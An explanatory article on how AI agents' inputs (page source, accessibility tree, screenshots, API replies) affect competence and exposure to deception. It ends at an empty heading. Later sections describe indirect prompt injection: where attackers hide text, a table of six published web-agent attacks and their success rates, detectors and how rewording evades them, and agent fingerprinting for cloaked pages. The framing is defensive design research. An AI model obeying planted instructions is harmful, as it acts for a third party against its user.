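# Observation spaces for AI agents: effects on competence and on exposure to deception

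## What an agent observes and how it is shown

An AI agent is a program that uses a model, usually a large language model, to carry out a task over several steps. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes it as software that prompts a model repeatedly, acts on each output (for example by calling a function the model selected) and puts the result into the next prompt. People use agents to fill in forms, compare prices, edit files, play games and move robot arms. In each case, the model receives information about its surroundings only through inputs that the software prepares, such as the source code of a web page, a screenshot or a database's reply. An agent's observation space is the set of all inputs it can receive about its environment.

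Whoever builds an agent has to choose its observation space. The agent will probably fail if its inputs omit something the task depends on. If other people can write to an input, they can use it to mislead the agent.

### The agent loop

Suppose an agent is buying a mug from an online shop. At any moment, the shop and the browser are in some state, which includes the orders in the shop's database, the page open in the browser, and its scroll position. The agent receives an observation of that state and picks an action, such as a click. The action changes the state, and the agent receives a new observation. This repeats until the agent stops or reaches a step limit.

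Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, a set of self-hosted websites for testing agents, write the environment as four parts: states S, actions A, observations O and a transition function T. If the state at step t is sₜ and the agent takes action aₜ, the next state is sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ). The observation function, f, is the rule that turns the true state into what the agent receives, so that oₜ = f(sₜ). The policy, π, is the rule by which the agent picks its action:

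aₜ = π(i, o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

where i is the user's instruction. In practice the model seldom receives the whole history. He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *WebVoyager*, an agent for live websites, kept only the three most recent observations in the prompt, on the grounds that a long series of old pages may confuse the model. They kept the full record of its own thoughts and actions.

*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024), a sequel to WebArena with tasks that need images, describes this set-up as a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action; "partially observable" means that the agent receives oₜ and never sₜ itself. If two states s and s′ produce the same observation, f(s) = f(s′), then an agent with the same instruction and the same history has no basis for treating them differently, however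 capable its model is. It can tell them apart only by acting and observing the result. The choice between inputs therefore depends in good part on which states give the same observation under each one.

### One page in four forms

Take a checkout page with a photo of a blue mug, a Buy button, a newsletter banner that covers the button, and a sentence that sits far beyond the left edge of the screen. Its HTML, the source code of the page, could look like this:

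```html
<h1>Checkout</h1>
<img src="mug-4471.jpg" alt="Ceramic mug">
<p>Total: $18.00</p>
<p style="position:absolute; left:-10000px">Price includes sales tax.</p>
<button style="position:absolute; top:420px">Buy</button>
<div style="position:absolute; top:400px; width:100%; height:90px; background:white">
  Join our newsletter <button>Close</button>
</div>
```

The browser turns this code into the DOM, a live tree of elements that scripts on the page can go on changing after it has loaded. From the DOM it then builds a second tree, the accessibility tree, for screen readers and similar tools. According to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, a reference page for web developers, an object in this tree has a name, a description, a role (button, link, list) and a state (checked, collapsed). As text, the tree for the checkout page comes to a few lines:

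```
[1] heading "Checkout"
[2] image "Ceramic mug"
[3] StaticText "Total: $18.00"
[4] StaticText "Price includes sales tax."
[5] button "Buy"
[6] StaticText "Join our newsletter"
[7] button "Close"
```

A screenshot is a grid of coloured pixels. The screenshot of this page shows the heading, a blue mug, the total and, below that, a white strip with the words "Join our newsletter" and a Close button. It doesn't show a Buy button.

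With a structured API the agent bypasses the page. It calls a named operation, say `get_cart`, and receives data fields:

```json
{"cart_id": "c-207",
 "items": [{"sku": "4471", "name": "Ceramic mug", "quantity": 1}],
 "total": 18.00, "currency": "USD", "tax_included": true}
```

To buy the mug it would call another operation, such as `place_order`, with the cart's number.

| Part of the page | HTML | Accessibility tree | Screenshot | API reply |
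|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy button | Label and position | Role and name | Missing | Missing; a separate operation places the order |
| Banner over the button | Text and position | Text and Close button, without position | Visible | Missing |
| Photo | File name and alternative text | Alternative text | The blue mug itself | Product name |
| Off-screen sentence | Full text | Full text | Missing | Only the fact, as a field |

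The HTML above contains coordinates from which a careful reader could work out that the banner overlaps the button, but many sites keep positioning rules in separate style sheets, which an agent that receives only the page source does not see. *Read More, Think More* (2026), which compares the two text forms, added layout information to its HTML for this or a similar reason. The accessibility tree has no such information. If the banner sat 200 pixels lower and left the button free, the tree would be identical, so f gives the same observation for a page where the click works and one where it fails.

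*The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) lists overlapping elements, background colours, fonts and the contents of images among the information that the DOM and the accessibility tree do not convey. BrowserGym, a toolkit used in many web-agent experiments, therefore also provides a screenshot, along with each element's bounding box and a visibility ratio between 0 and 1. The boxes would show that Buy lies inside the banner's rectangle, but not which of the two is on top.

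An agent that reads only the tree can still discover that an element is covered by trying to click it. Playwright, the browser-control library underneath BrowserGym, checks before a click whether another element would capture it, as Playwright's *Auto-waiting* page explains, and reports an error if the obstruction persists. BrowserGym includes the error text in the next observation. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues give the example of a search button behind an auto-complete menu, where the failed click prompts the agent to try something else. Error messages are therefore a separate channel through which content enters the observation, alongside image pixels and element labels.

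Text can be hidden in several ways that affect the representations differently, as W3C's *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree* shows. Text positioned off screen stays in the tree. The style rule `display:none` removes text from both the screen and the tree but not from the source, and a label hidden this way can still supply another element's name. The attribute `aria-hidden` removes text from the tree but leaves it on screen. None of these methods is suspicious in itself. web.dev's *Hiding and updating content* gives off-screen positioning as a way to write text for screen readers only. Definitions of "visible" also differ. W3C counts content as visible if making it transparent would change some pixel that a user can scroll to. Playwright counts any element with a non-empty box as visible, even at zero opacity, so the off-screen sentence on the checkout page is visible by its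 definition. Attackers can use these differences, since a filter that removes "invisible" text will miss hidden text that its definition counts as visible.

Scrolling produces a milder version of the same difference. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll before it can pick a button lower on the page, while an agent that reads the DOM or the tree may have that button in its input from the start.

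An API's designers decide what its replies contain. The reply above includes the information from the sales-tax sentence because somebody defined a field for it. It omits the mug's colour, so an agent told to buy a blue mug could not confirm from this reply that it had the right one.

### Set-of-marks, grounding and the harness

Grounding means finding the right element or screen position for an intended action, such as pressing Buy. Zhou and colleagues let agents select an element either by its coordinates (x, y) or by an identifier that precedes it in the text, so that `click [1582]` presses the element listed as `[1582] Add to Cart`. With identifiers, grounding becomes a choice among n listed elements. An agent that reads the checkout page's tree would answer `click [5]`, while an agent with only a screenshot has to give coordinates.

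Models in 2023 were bad at giving the coordinates of objects in images. Yang, Zhang et al. (2023) noted in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* that GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision model, could hardly give accurate coordinates for a dog in a picture. They used segmentation software to divide the image into regions and printed a number on each, so that the model could answer "9" to mean the laptop on the right. He et al. adapted the idea to web pages, replacing segmentation with a script that finds the interactive elements from the page's code and draws a numbered box around each one on the screenshot.

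On the web, set-of-marks combines a picture of the rendered page with a list of boxes from the DOM. WebVoyager also gives the model each element's text and type, and sometimes its `aria-label`, a label written for screen readers that need not appear on screen. On the checkout page, a script that draws a box for every button in the DOM would draw one for Buy on top of the banner, over pixels that belong to the newsletter strip. A script that first tests which element is topmost would draw no box for Buy. The two scripts would give the model different pictures of the same page, and neither would exactly match what a customer sees.

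The harness, the software around a model, builds the model's observations and carries out its actions, so decisions about what the model is shown are made there. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. It describes one part of the harness as an "observation interface" that turns raw signals such as DOM states, screenshots and API responses into something the model can use. The observation function of a real agent therefore has several steps. For a web agent, the browser produces a tree or an image, and the harness filters it, shortens it and writes it out.

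Small choices in that chain can matter. According to *Region4Web* (2026), BrowserGym writes each node as an identifier, role, name and value, and removes generic wrapper elements that have no properties. Removing them saves space but can flatten groups into a single list, which may make it harder to tell which Buy button goes with which price on a page with several products.

*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 68 web-agent projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars. Of these, 67.7% encode pages as text and 39.8% use screenshots or rendered layouts; the shares overlap because some projects support both. The paper also warns that when a model seems more resistant to attack in one harness (the software around the model), the harness may be the reason. The same caution applies to any comparison of representations in which the harness also changed.

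### How the options developed

Early language-model agents for the web mostly read text. He et al. describe how WebGPT (2021) browsed in a text-only environment and how later agents shortened or restructured HTML because full pages were too long. Mind2Web (2023) stored real sites as static HTML snapshots, which become outdated. When Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) rechecked 780 of its tasks for *WebCanvas* about a year later, 96 no longer worked on the live sites. Among other 2023 systems, WebGUM combined HTML with screenshots, and Pix2Act used screenshots alone.

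In the same year, WebArena offered the HTML, a screenshot and the accessibility tree for each page, with an option to limit each to the part on screen. Researchers could therefore change the representation while keeping the task fixed. VisualWebArena added set-of-marks as a fourth mode in 2024, along with 910 tasks that depend on what pages look like. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans desktop, mobile and web, supports screenshots, trees and both combined. It uses screenshots alone for its main results because every platform can supply them, while not every application exposes clean structured data about its interface.

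### Counterparts in games and robotics

A game-playing agent can read the game's memory, which holds exact positions and scores, even for objects off screen. It can instead receive the pixels a player would see, or a text description that another program generates from the memory. These three inputs correspond roughly to the API reply, the screenshot and the accessibility tree.

A robot usually receives joint state (the angles and speeds measured by sensors in its joints), object state (where objects are, which a simulator supplies exactly and a physical robot has to estimate), camera images, and depth (the distance to the surface at each pixel). In the safety benchmark *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), agents built on vision-language models receive images of the scene, a list of its objects and what can be done with each, and a written description of the layout. Vision-language-action models, which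 output the robot's movements directly, receive only images.

### Deception and the two success rates

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions that someone plants in content an agent reads and that the agent then treats as commands. According to NIST, this happens because generative models "combine the data and instruction channels", so the user's request and the text of a web page reach the model in the same stream. The attacker is a third party, and the victim is often the user. On the checkout page, a planted command could be in the off-screen sentence, where a person looking at the screen would not see it.

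Deceptive design is an interface arranged to mislead. Wu and colleagues include both deceptive interface elements and social-engineering content in this category. If the Close button on the banner signed the visitor up for a paid subscription, that would be deceptive design, and it could mislead a person as well as an agent. A filter that searches for commands would find nothing to remove, because deceptive design needs no planted instruction.

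The task success rate is the share of tasks an agent completes as the user asked. Zhou and colleagues judge success by outcome. If the instruction is to place an order, their code checks whether the order exists, regardless of the steps the agent took. The attack success rate is the share of attack trials in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. In the hijacking tests that NIST describes, each trial pairs a legitimate user task with a malicious one, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious one.

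The two rates do not add up to 100%, since an agent can buy the mug and also do what the attacker asked, or do neither. The UK AI Security Institute's *AgentDojo* page, which documents a widely used set of such tests, therefore lists three scores: tasks solved without attacks, tasks solved under attack, and whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal.

An attack success rate can be low because the agent is unable to operate the page, rather than because it resists the attack. For example, an agent that can't get past a banner will never reach the item an attacker wants it to buy. Wu and colleagues therefore pair every attack with a harmless task that requires the same interactions, and they count a failed attack as a defence only if the agent can complete the harmless task. Suppose an attack succeeds in 12 of 100 trials, but the agent could not have operated the page in 40 of them. The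 attack success rate is 12% over all trials and 20% over the 60 in which the agent was able to act. Counting all trials makes a representation that hinders the agent look safer than it is.

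## Deciding what the agent needs to see

The choice of inputs starts from the task. List the states the agent may meet that call for different actions, then check whether the candidate representation gives a different observation for each. Suppose the user asks for a blue mug at no more than $18 including tax. For the checkout page, the list could begin like this:

| Two possible states | Right action in each | Inputs that tell them apart |
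|---|---|---|
| Buy is free, or the banner covers it | Click Buy, or close the banner first | Screenshot; HTML if it includes positions |
| The mug is blue, or red | Buy, or go back | Screenshot |
| The total includes tax, or the shop adds tax later | Buy, or stop | HTML, accessibility tree, API reply |
| Nobody has ordered yet, or an earlier click placed the order and the page did not change | Buy, or stop | None of these; the agent needs a record of its actions or a list of orders |

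The list depends on the available actions as well as the task. An agent that orders through `place_order` never uses the button, so it doesn't need the information in the first row.

### Aliasing and sufficiency

Two states are aliased under a representation if they produce the same observation. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) describes two early remedies. Whitehead and Ballard (1991) had the agent identify and avoid aliased states, and Chrisman (1992) gave it a short-term memory. *ScreenSearch* (2026), a paper on agents that explore desktop software, uses the term more narrowly, only for observations that fail to distinguish states requiring different behaviour. The wider definition is more convenient here because it includes harmless aliasing, which is common. For example, two checkout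 pages that differ only in their tracking code can look the same to the agent without causing problems.

*Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (Huang, 2026) calls each group of states that produce the same observation an aliasing cell. A representation is sufficient for a task if the states in each cell share a best action. Leaving aside states that never occur, an agent can do as well with the representation as with the full state exactly when this condition holds.

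Sufficiency depends on the set of tasks, and *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021) defines it that way. The accessibility tree may be sufficient for buying a mug, but if it omits color, it is insufficient for buying a blue one. The paper also warns that reinforcement learning can fail to find the best policy even when the representation is rich enough to express it.

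### A button that is covered in 30 percent of visits

Suppose a banner covers the Buy button in 30% of visits and sits lower on the page in the other 70%. Since the accessibility tree is the same either way, an agent that reads only the tree and always clicks Buy succeeds in at most 70% of visits, however good its model is.

Guessing doesn't help. Say that only the first action counts, and that the agent clicks Buy with probability q and Close otherwise. Its success rate is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. For two states with one right action each, Huang gives the loss from aliasing as

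m × min(p, 1 − p)

where m is the share of all cases that fall in the cell and p is the probability of one of the two states within it. This is the standard formula for the error of the best possible guess. Here m = 1 and p = 0.3, so the loss is 0.3. If only half of the agent's tasks went through this page, the loss would be 0.15. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) separates such representation error from modelling error, which is the part a better model can reduce.

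The 70% limit no longer applies if the agent can safely do something else first. If closing the banner is harmless, an agent that always presses Close and then Buy will succeed on every visit. The two states are still aliased, but they share a best first action, so the tree is sufficient. It would not be sufficient if pressing Close signed the visitor up for a subscription. The agent could also click Buy, read the error message that Playwright returns, and then close the banner. Without memory or an error message, it would keep clicking the covered button until it ran out of steps. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar case, in which an agent without memory looks for a printer. Any fixed rule from observations to moves takes it an infinite number of steps on average.

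*The GUI Is Not the State* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) deliberately produced aliasing in real Android apps. Each of its 800 pairs consists of two histories that end on the same screen and continue with the same action but lead to different results, such as pasting after having copied different text. The paper tested three world models, which predict the next screen and could help an agent plan. Given only the current screen and the action, the models predicted both results correctly in 0% of pairs, as they had to, because a deterministic model gives the same answer to the same input. When given the true hidden state, they got both right in 70% to 89% of pairs, so most of the failures came from the missing input.

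It is less clear how much this matters in everyday use. On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, Liu and colleagues added an estimate of the hidden state to the world model that two agents relied on. The agents' success rates rose by only 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points.

### Blackwell's theorem

Adding an input can separate aliased states. For an ideal agent it can never do harm, by a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, treats an experiment as a rule that gives each state a probability distribution over observations. An observation function is a rule of this kind. Call g a garbling of f if someone could produce g's observations from f's alone, by dropping details or adding noise, without consulting the true state. As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out, three conditions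 are then equivalent:

1. g is a garbling of f.
2. Every decision strategy achievable with g is also achievable with f.
3. Every ideal decision maker does at least as well with f as with g, whatever its prior beliefs and whatever it stands to lose.

In symbols, the best achievable result with f is

V(f) = Σₒ P(o) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | o) u(s, a)

where u(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. If g is a garbling of f, then V(f) ≥ V(g) for every prior and every u. This direction is easy to see, since an agent with f could garble its own observations and then act as it would have with g. The converse is harder: if f is at least as good for every task, then g must be a garbling of f. In 1951 Blackwell proved the converse when there are only two states and left the general case open. The full theorem is usually credited to that paper together with another from 1953.

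A tree plus a screenshot ranks above the tree alone, because discarding the screenshot leaves the tree. The tree and the screenshot can't be ranked against each other, since the screenshot lacks the off-screen sentence and the tree lacks the mug's colour. Which is better depends on the task, so the designer has to use the list of states to choose. Even page source doesn't automatically rank above the tree, because it can lack the style sheet that hides an element.

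The theorem is about the best achievable result. It assumes that the reader draws every correct inference from what it observes, that reading uses no resources, and that the source does not adapt to the reader. All three assumptions can fail for real agents.

### Limited readers and the cost of reading

A reader that draws slightly wrong conclusions can end up worse off for having read something. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives an example, adapted here to shopping. An offer gains the buyer 20 if it is genuine and loses 30 if it is fake. The two are equally likely, so the buyer should decline. The buyer then reads a review, which either proves the offer is fake or raises the probability that it is genuine to 9/16. Accepting is worthwhile only if that probability is above 3/5, so an ideal reader still declines and loses nothing. A buyer who overreacts and takes the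 probability to be 5/8 accepts, and loses about 1.9 on average each time the review is favourable.

A reader who underreacts to evidence can do worse with more detail. With the same payoffs, Whitmeyer considers a reader whose beliefs move only halfway from the prior to the correct value. Working through the numbers gives this reader an average of 5.0 from a coarse signal and 4.6 from a more detailed one, because it wrongly declines after the middle result. Among rules that transform correct beliefs in a fixed way, only exact Bayesian updating never does worse with more information and sometimes does better.

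Liu and colleagues measured something similar in an 8-billion-parameter language model. Given the full history of an app session, the model identified the hidden state exactly 24.6% of the time. When another agent's memory system first condensed the history into notes, the same model was right 42.5% of the time, even though the notes could not contain more evidence about the state than the history they came from. The comparison is not quite fair, since writing the notes takes extra processing by a model. Not every summary helped, either. With one method, the share of pairs in which the model recovered both states fell from 17.8% to 12.5%.

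The full history contained most of the answer, since a 2-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained to recover the state from it succeeded 88.6% of the time. The main limit was therefore the untrained reader. The experiment did not isolate the effect of length, but it shows that a designer can't assume an agent will use a fact just because it is in the input.

Reading an input also takes time and money. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) reviews how economists have treated such costs. Radner (2000) counted observation, computation, memory, communication and delay as possible costs, and Sims (2003) and others modelled agents that choose what to observe by weighing its value for the decision against the cost of the information. On this view, the agent should maximise V(f) minus the cost of reading f, so a richer input can be a worse choice if its extra cost exceeds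 its extra value.

### Causal confusion in imitation learning

In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a policy learns to predict an expert's action from the observation at that moment. Extra inputs can improve the policy's predictions but make it behave worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example, in which a car's dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light, so it learns to brake only when the light is on. On the road, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is still off. A policy trained with the dashboard masked has to use the view of the pedestrian instead, and it drives well.

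The experiments used MountainCar (getting an underpowered car up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Some policies received the ordinary observation, while others also received the previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the game screen. Both groups used the same networks and demonstrations. All the policies predicted the expert's actions on held-out data with almost no error. When they acted for themselves, the ordinary policies approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Those that also received the previous action needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the policy that received the previous action played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions better.

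Experts often repeat their previous action, so in the recordings that action is a good predictor of the next one. Once the policy is in control, the previous action is its own, so a mistake makes it more likely to repeat the mistake. This is compatible with Blackwell's theorem, since a policy that ignored the previous action would do as well as one that never saw it. Training doesn't find that policy because using the previous action improves the training score.

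de Haan and colleagues also cite driving results by Wang and others in the video game GTA V. Policies with a history of the car's positions predicted the expert better (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). They drove about half as far and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the collision counts varied a lot.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues trained one network with randomly chosen inputs masked, then ran it with different masks to find out which inputs to ignore. On MountainCar and Hopper, the method recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes. It works less well when the cue is mixed with useful variables, and they tested it only in simple settings where they had added the cue themselves.

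In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) dispute the diagnosis. They argue that these experiments are not statistically confounded, because the learner observes all the relevant variables. They attribute the poor results to too little data or an unsuitable model, and argue that feedback makes the problem worse because the policy's errors take it to states that the expert seldom visited. If a policy errs on a share ε of the expert's states, its total error over T steps can grow as T²ε. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, that bound allows 100 mistakes, against about one if errors did not compound. They report that stronger optimisation and different model classes gave reasonable results where de Haan and colleagues had found poor ones.

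If Spencer and colleagues are right, a designer with enough data and a suitable model can keep the extra input; otherwise it may be safer to remove it. Either way, error on held-out recordings is a poor guide to which inputs to use, so the designer has to compare them by letting the agent act.

Later work has found related failures. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with policies that infer their previous action from past observations and repeat it, so leaving the action out of the input is not always enough. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) used human takeovers to train a small module that corrects a robot model's movements. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 57.5% of trials without the module and 95% with it. When the module also received the main model's proposed movement,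 success fell to 40%, lower than without the module, though the number of trials was small. These tests involve games, driving and robots. Web agents trained on recorded sessions could plausibly copy their last click in the same way, but the experiments do not show that they do.

### An adversary in the added channel

Blackwell's theorem treats the source of information as fixed, but a person who can write to an input may change it once they know the agent reads it. In theory, this does not always make the input harmful. According to *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020), more information cannot hurt a player in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, provided that both play optimally. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) shows that it can in other games. For example, when moving first is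 an advantage, the second player is worse off for seeing the first player's move.

Trained agents can lose even in zero-sum games. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) used simulated contests between two humanoid robots, each of which observes the positions of the other's joints. In one contest, a runner has to get past a blocker. The researchers trained an adversarial blocker against a runner whose policy was fixed, for less than 3% of the runner's training time. The blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner usually fell over without being touched.

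They then hid the blocker from the runner by replacing its position with a constant:

| Blocker | Wins against a runner that sees it | Wins against a runner that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | At most 1% |

Seeing the opponent helped the runner against a normal blocker but made it lose far more often to the adversarial one. The adversary's 1% win rate against the blind runner overstates that runner's robustness, because the adversary had trained only against the runner that could see. Retraining the sighted runner against this adversary cut the adversary's wins to around 10%, but a new adversary then beat the retrained runner by tripping it.

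How strongly an agent reacts to what it reads also affects how far others can exploit it. *The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) proves that a hostile party can impose unlimited expected losses on an agent that overreacts to information, but cannot exploit one that underreacts. In the paper's model, the hostile party designs the agent's choices and does not write the observation. The result therefore applies to planted text only by analogy, though an agent that obeys any instruction it reads is an extreme case of overreaction.

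The choice of input should depend on both which states it lets the agent distinguish and how much text an outsider can put in it. Suppose an agent needs to know whether the total price of a mug includes tax. It could read the full page source, or the harness could pass it just the true-or-false field from the API. The agent could find the answer from either, but the page source also lets anyone who can write to the page put whole sentences in front of the agent.

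## Listing who can write to each input

After deciding which facts the agent needs, the designer should list who can write to each input that would supply those facts. On the checkout page, the shop's owner writes most of the text, but the photo may come from an outside seller and the banner from a marketing firm. A page with reviews would also contain text from customers.

The table gives the usual cases. "Seen" means a user looking at the same page, app or room could see the content, "hidden" means they could not, and "both" means the writer can add either kind.

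| Writer | Page source | Accessibility tree | Screenshot | API or tool reply | Robot's camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site owner | Both | Both | Both | Hidden | No |
| Advertiser | Both | Both | Both | Hidden | Seen |
| Another user of the site | Both | Both | Both | Hidden | No |
| App maker | No | Both | Both | Hidden | No |
| Tool provider | No | No | No | Hidden | No |
| Passer-by | No | No | No | No | Seen |

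These entries are a starting point, since much depends on the site. For example, a forum that strips formatting from posts gives its users fewer ways to hide text. API replies count as hidden, even when a field repeats a review shown on the page, because users seldom see the replies themselves. Screenshots can have hidden content because an image can include pixel changes too faint for a person to notice.

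Page source has the most places to hide text. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) collected hidden text from HTML comments, image descriptions, page metadata, screen-reader labels, invisible Unicode characters and elements hidden by styling.

### Why dropping a channel closes a route

If an input leaves out a channel, whoever writes to that channel loses a way to influence the agent. The argument has two premises:

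1. The agent chooses its action from the user's instruction, its observations and its own past actions, and from nothing else about the world.
2. If a writer changes only content that the observation function drops, the observations stay the same.

The agent therefore acts as it would have without the change, or with the same probabilities if the model samples its answers. This is another case of aliasing, but here it helps the agent. A command in the off-screen sentence on the checkout page can't affect an agent that receives only screenshots, even if its model readily follows planted text.

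The second premise has to hold for everything the model receives, at every step. A harness might drop the page source, for example, but still return browser error messages that quote part of it. A designer can test the premise by changing the content of the dropped channel and comparing the complete prompts before and after.

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detecting prompt injection in web agents, lists the observations that each of six published attacks contaminates. Below, "marks text" means the written list of elements that accompanies a set-of-marks screenshot.

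| Attack | Writer | What the writer adds | Contaminated observations | Highest attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VWA-Adv | Another user | Altered product image | Screenshot, image, caption | 67% |
| EIA | Site owner | Faint page element | Screenshot, tree, HTML | 70% |
| Pop-up | Site owner | Pop-up | Screenshot, tree, marks text | 86% |
| WASP | Another user | Post | Screenshot, tree, marks text, HTML | 97.6% |
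| WebInject | Site owner | Pixel changes | Screenshot, HTML | 99.9% |
| VPI | Site owner or another user | Pop-up, email or message | Screenshot, tree, marks text, HTML | 100% |

By this list, an agent that reads only the accessibility tree would avoid VWA-Adv and WebInject, and one that reads only the marks text would also avoid EIA. The screenshot appears in every row, but that is partly because the six attacks chosen don't include one that relies solely on text not shown on screen. The success rates can't be used to rank the representations either, because they come from different set-ups.

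In the benchmark's version of the Pop-up attack, the attacker edits the page's source, so the HTML presumably contains the pop-up too. WebInject shows that an input can contain an attack without passing on its effect. The HTML includes the code that changes the pixels, but it is the resulting screenshot that misleads the agent.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the harness replaces each image with a caption, so that a text-only agent can learn the mug's colour. The pixels no longer reach the agent's model, but the seller who uploads the photo can still influence the caption. The attacks in VWA-Adv do this by making small changes to a product image so that the captioning model writes what the attacker wants. This case doesn't refute the argument, because its second premise, that the observation doesn't change, is false here.

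A summariser, a second model that reads the full page and passes on a shorter version, creates the same problem. Restricting its output format limits the damage. If it can return only "tax included" or "tax not included", a planted sentence could still make it return the wrong one, but it could not pass a command on to the agent.

Dropping a channel doesn't protect the agent from the content that remains in the observation, which can mislead even when it is true. A seller might display only the favourable reviews, all of them genuine. Dropping a channel can also make this worse. Suppose the total is $18 and a small image beside it is labelled "members only". An agent that reads the tree, where the image has no description, receives the correct price without the condition. A seller who knows the agent can't see such images could put every awkward condition in them.

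The last case concerns what happens after the agent has chosen an action. The action stays the same, but its result, T(s, a), depends on the true state. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes attacks that use the interval between observation and action. In one example, an overlay appears during that interval, so a click meant for a harmless button activates a different control. Clicks by coordinates are the most exposed, though clicks by element can also go wrong. The price can also change during the interval, so that an agent with an $18 limit reads an acceptable total and then buys at a higher one. Rereading the page just before clicking shortens the interval but does not remove it.

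### Hidden, discounted and convincing content

The designer can remove content hidden from people, such as the off-screen sentence, by limiting the agent's input to what the screen displays. This doesn't remove content that a user could see, which may need a different remedy.

That doesn't help with content that people see but ignore. A customer would probably skip a review that orders every shopping assistant to buy this mug, while an agent might obey it. The review is in the screenshot too, so the defence has to come from the model, a filter or a user who is watching. Such text may be common among sites that address AI systems. Chen and colleagues searched for phrases typical of prompt injection and of attempts to influence AI answers. Of the 77 sites where an agent's copy of the page contained such phrases, 76 sent the same text to ordinary browsers, though not necessarily where a visitor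 would see it on screen.

An invented review or a Close button that starts a subscription can fool both the user and the agent, so giving the agent the user's view would not expose either deception. The agent needs information from a source the deceiver can't write to, such as a bank's record of payments.

Filters work best when the attacker gives explicit commands. In WAInjectBench, Liu and colleagues tested 12 detectors, including combinations of detectors that flag a sample if any one of them does. The combined text detector caught 98% of VPI's web text and all the EIA samples with explicit instructions. Among samples without explicit instructions, it caught none from EIA and 8% of the captions from VWA-Adv. PromptArmor, one of the strongest text detectors, caught 70% of WASP's posts, but only 36% after the researchers rewrote them to remove the commands and keep the aim.

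Detection also depends on which representation the detector reads. Text detectors caught about 1% of the pop-ups, while OpenAI's GPT-4o caught 75% from screenshots. The combined image detector caught only 12% to 29% of pixel changes too faint to notice. The combined text detector flagged 2.5% of harmless comments and issue reports, and the researchers estimate that this rate would cause false alarms on about 15.5% of pages with an average number of such posts.

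### How a site can recognise an agent

The "seen" entries in the table of writers depend on the user and the agent receiving the same page. A site can send them different pages if it can tell them apart. Many agents give a name, such as ChatGPT-User, in the User-Agent header, the line of text that browsers and bots use to identify themselves. Others run in an ordinary browser and give no name, but a site may still recognise them by their fingerprint, a combination of technical and behavioural traits.

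*Whose Agent Are You?* tested this on six agents: AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern and the computer-use agents of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Each agent made 30 runs, following the same instructions to visit seven pages on a site built for the study. Thirty people and three conventional crawlers provided comparisons. The site recorded the timing of requests, how each client set up its encrypted connection, the request headers, and mouse, keyboard and scrolling events. The researchers then trained a classifier of randomised decision trees, testing it each time on runs left out of its training data.

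Timing alone gave 86% accuracy, headers 82% and connection details 77%. Behaviour alone and all the evidence combined each gave 100%, but these two figures exclude the crawlers, which produced no mouse or keyboard events. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had nearly identical connections and headers but differed in how they moved the mouse and typed. After only three requests, the combined evidence gave an F1 score of just over 60%, a measure that balances missed and false identifications.

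The perfect score applies to known agents following one prompt on one site. The researchers did not test later versions of the agents or agents that tried to imitate people. They also collected the human visits on their own laptop, so some of the network evidence may have identified that machine. That would not explain the behavioural result, which stayed perfect after they removed the features most likely to reveal the source of the traffic.

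*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) reports a similar result from a test site where seven agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Detection based on typing, scrolling and mouse movements had an F1 score of 99.9%, against 82% for browser characteristics. Some agents pasted whole texts, and others typed with only a few milliseconds between keys. The commercial detection service of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, detected only one of the seven agents.

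Wang and colleagues saw some agents jump straight to an element further down the page, which suggests access to the DOM, while others scrolled in stages. A site might therefore be able to infer which representation an agent reads and plant text accordingly, although neither study tested this.

### Pages that only agents receive

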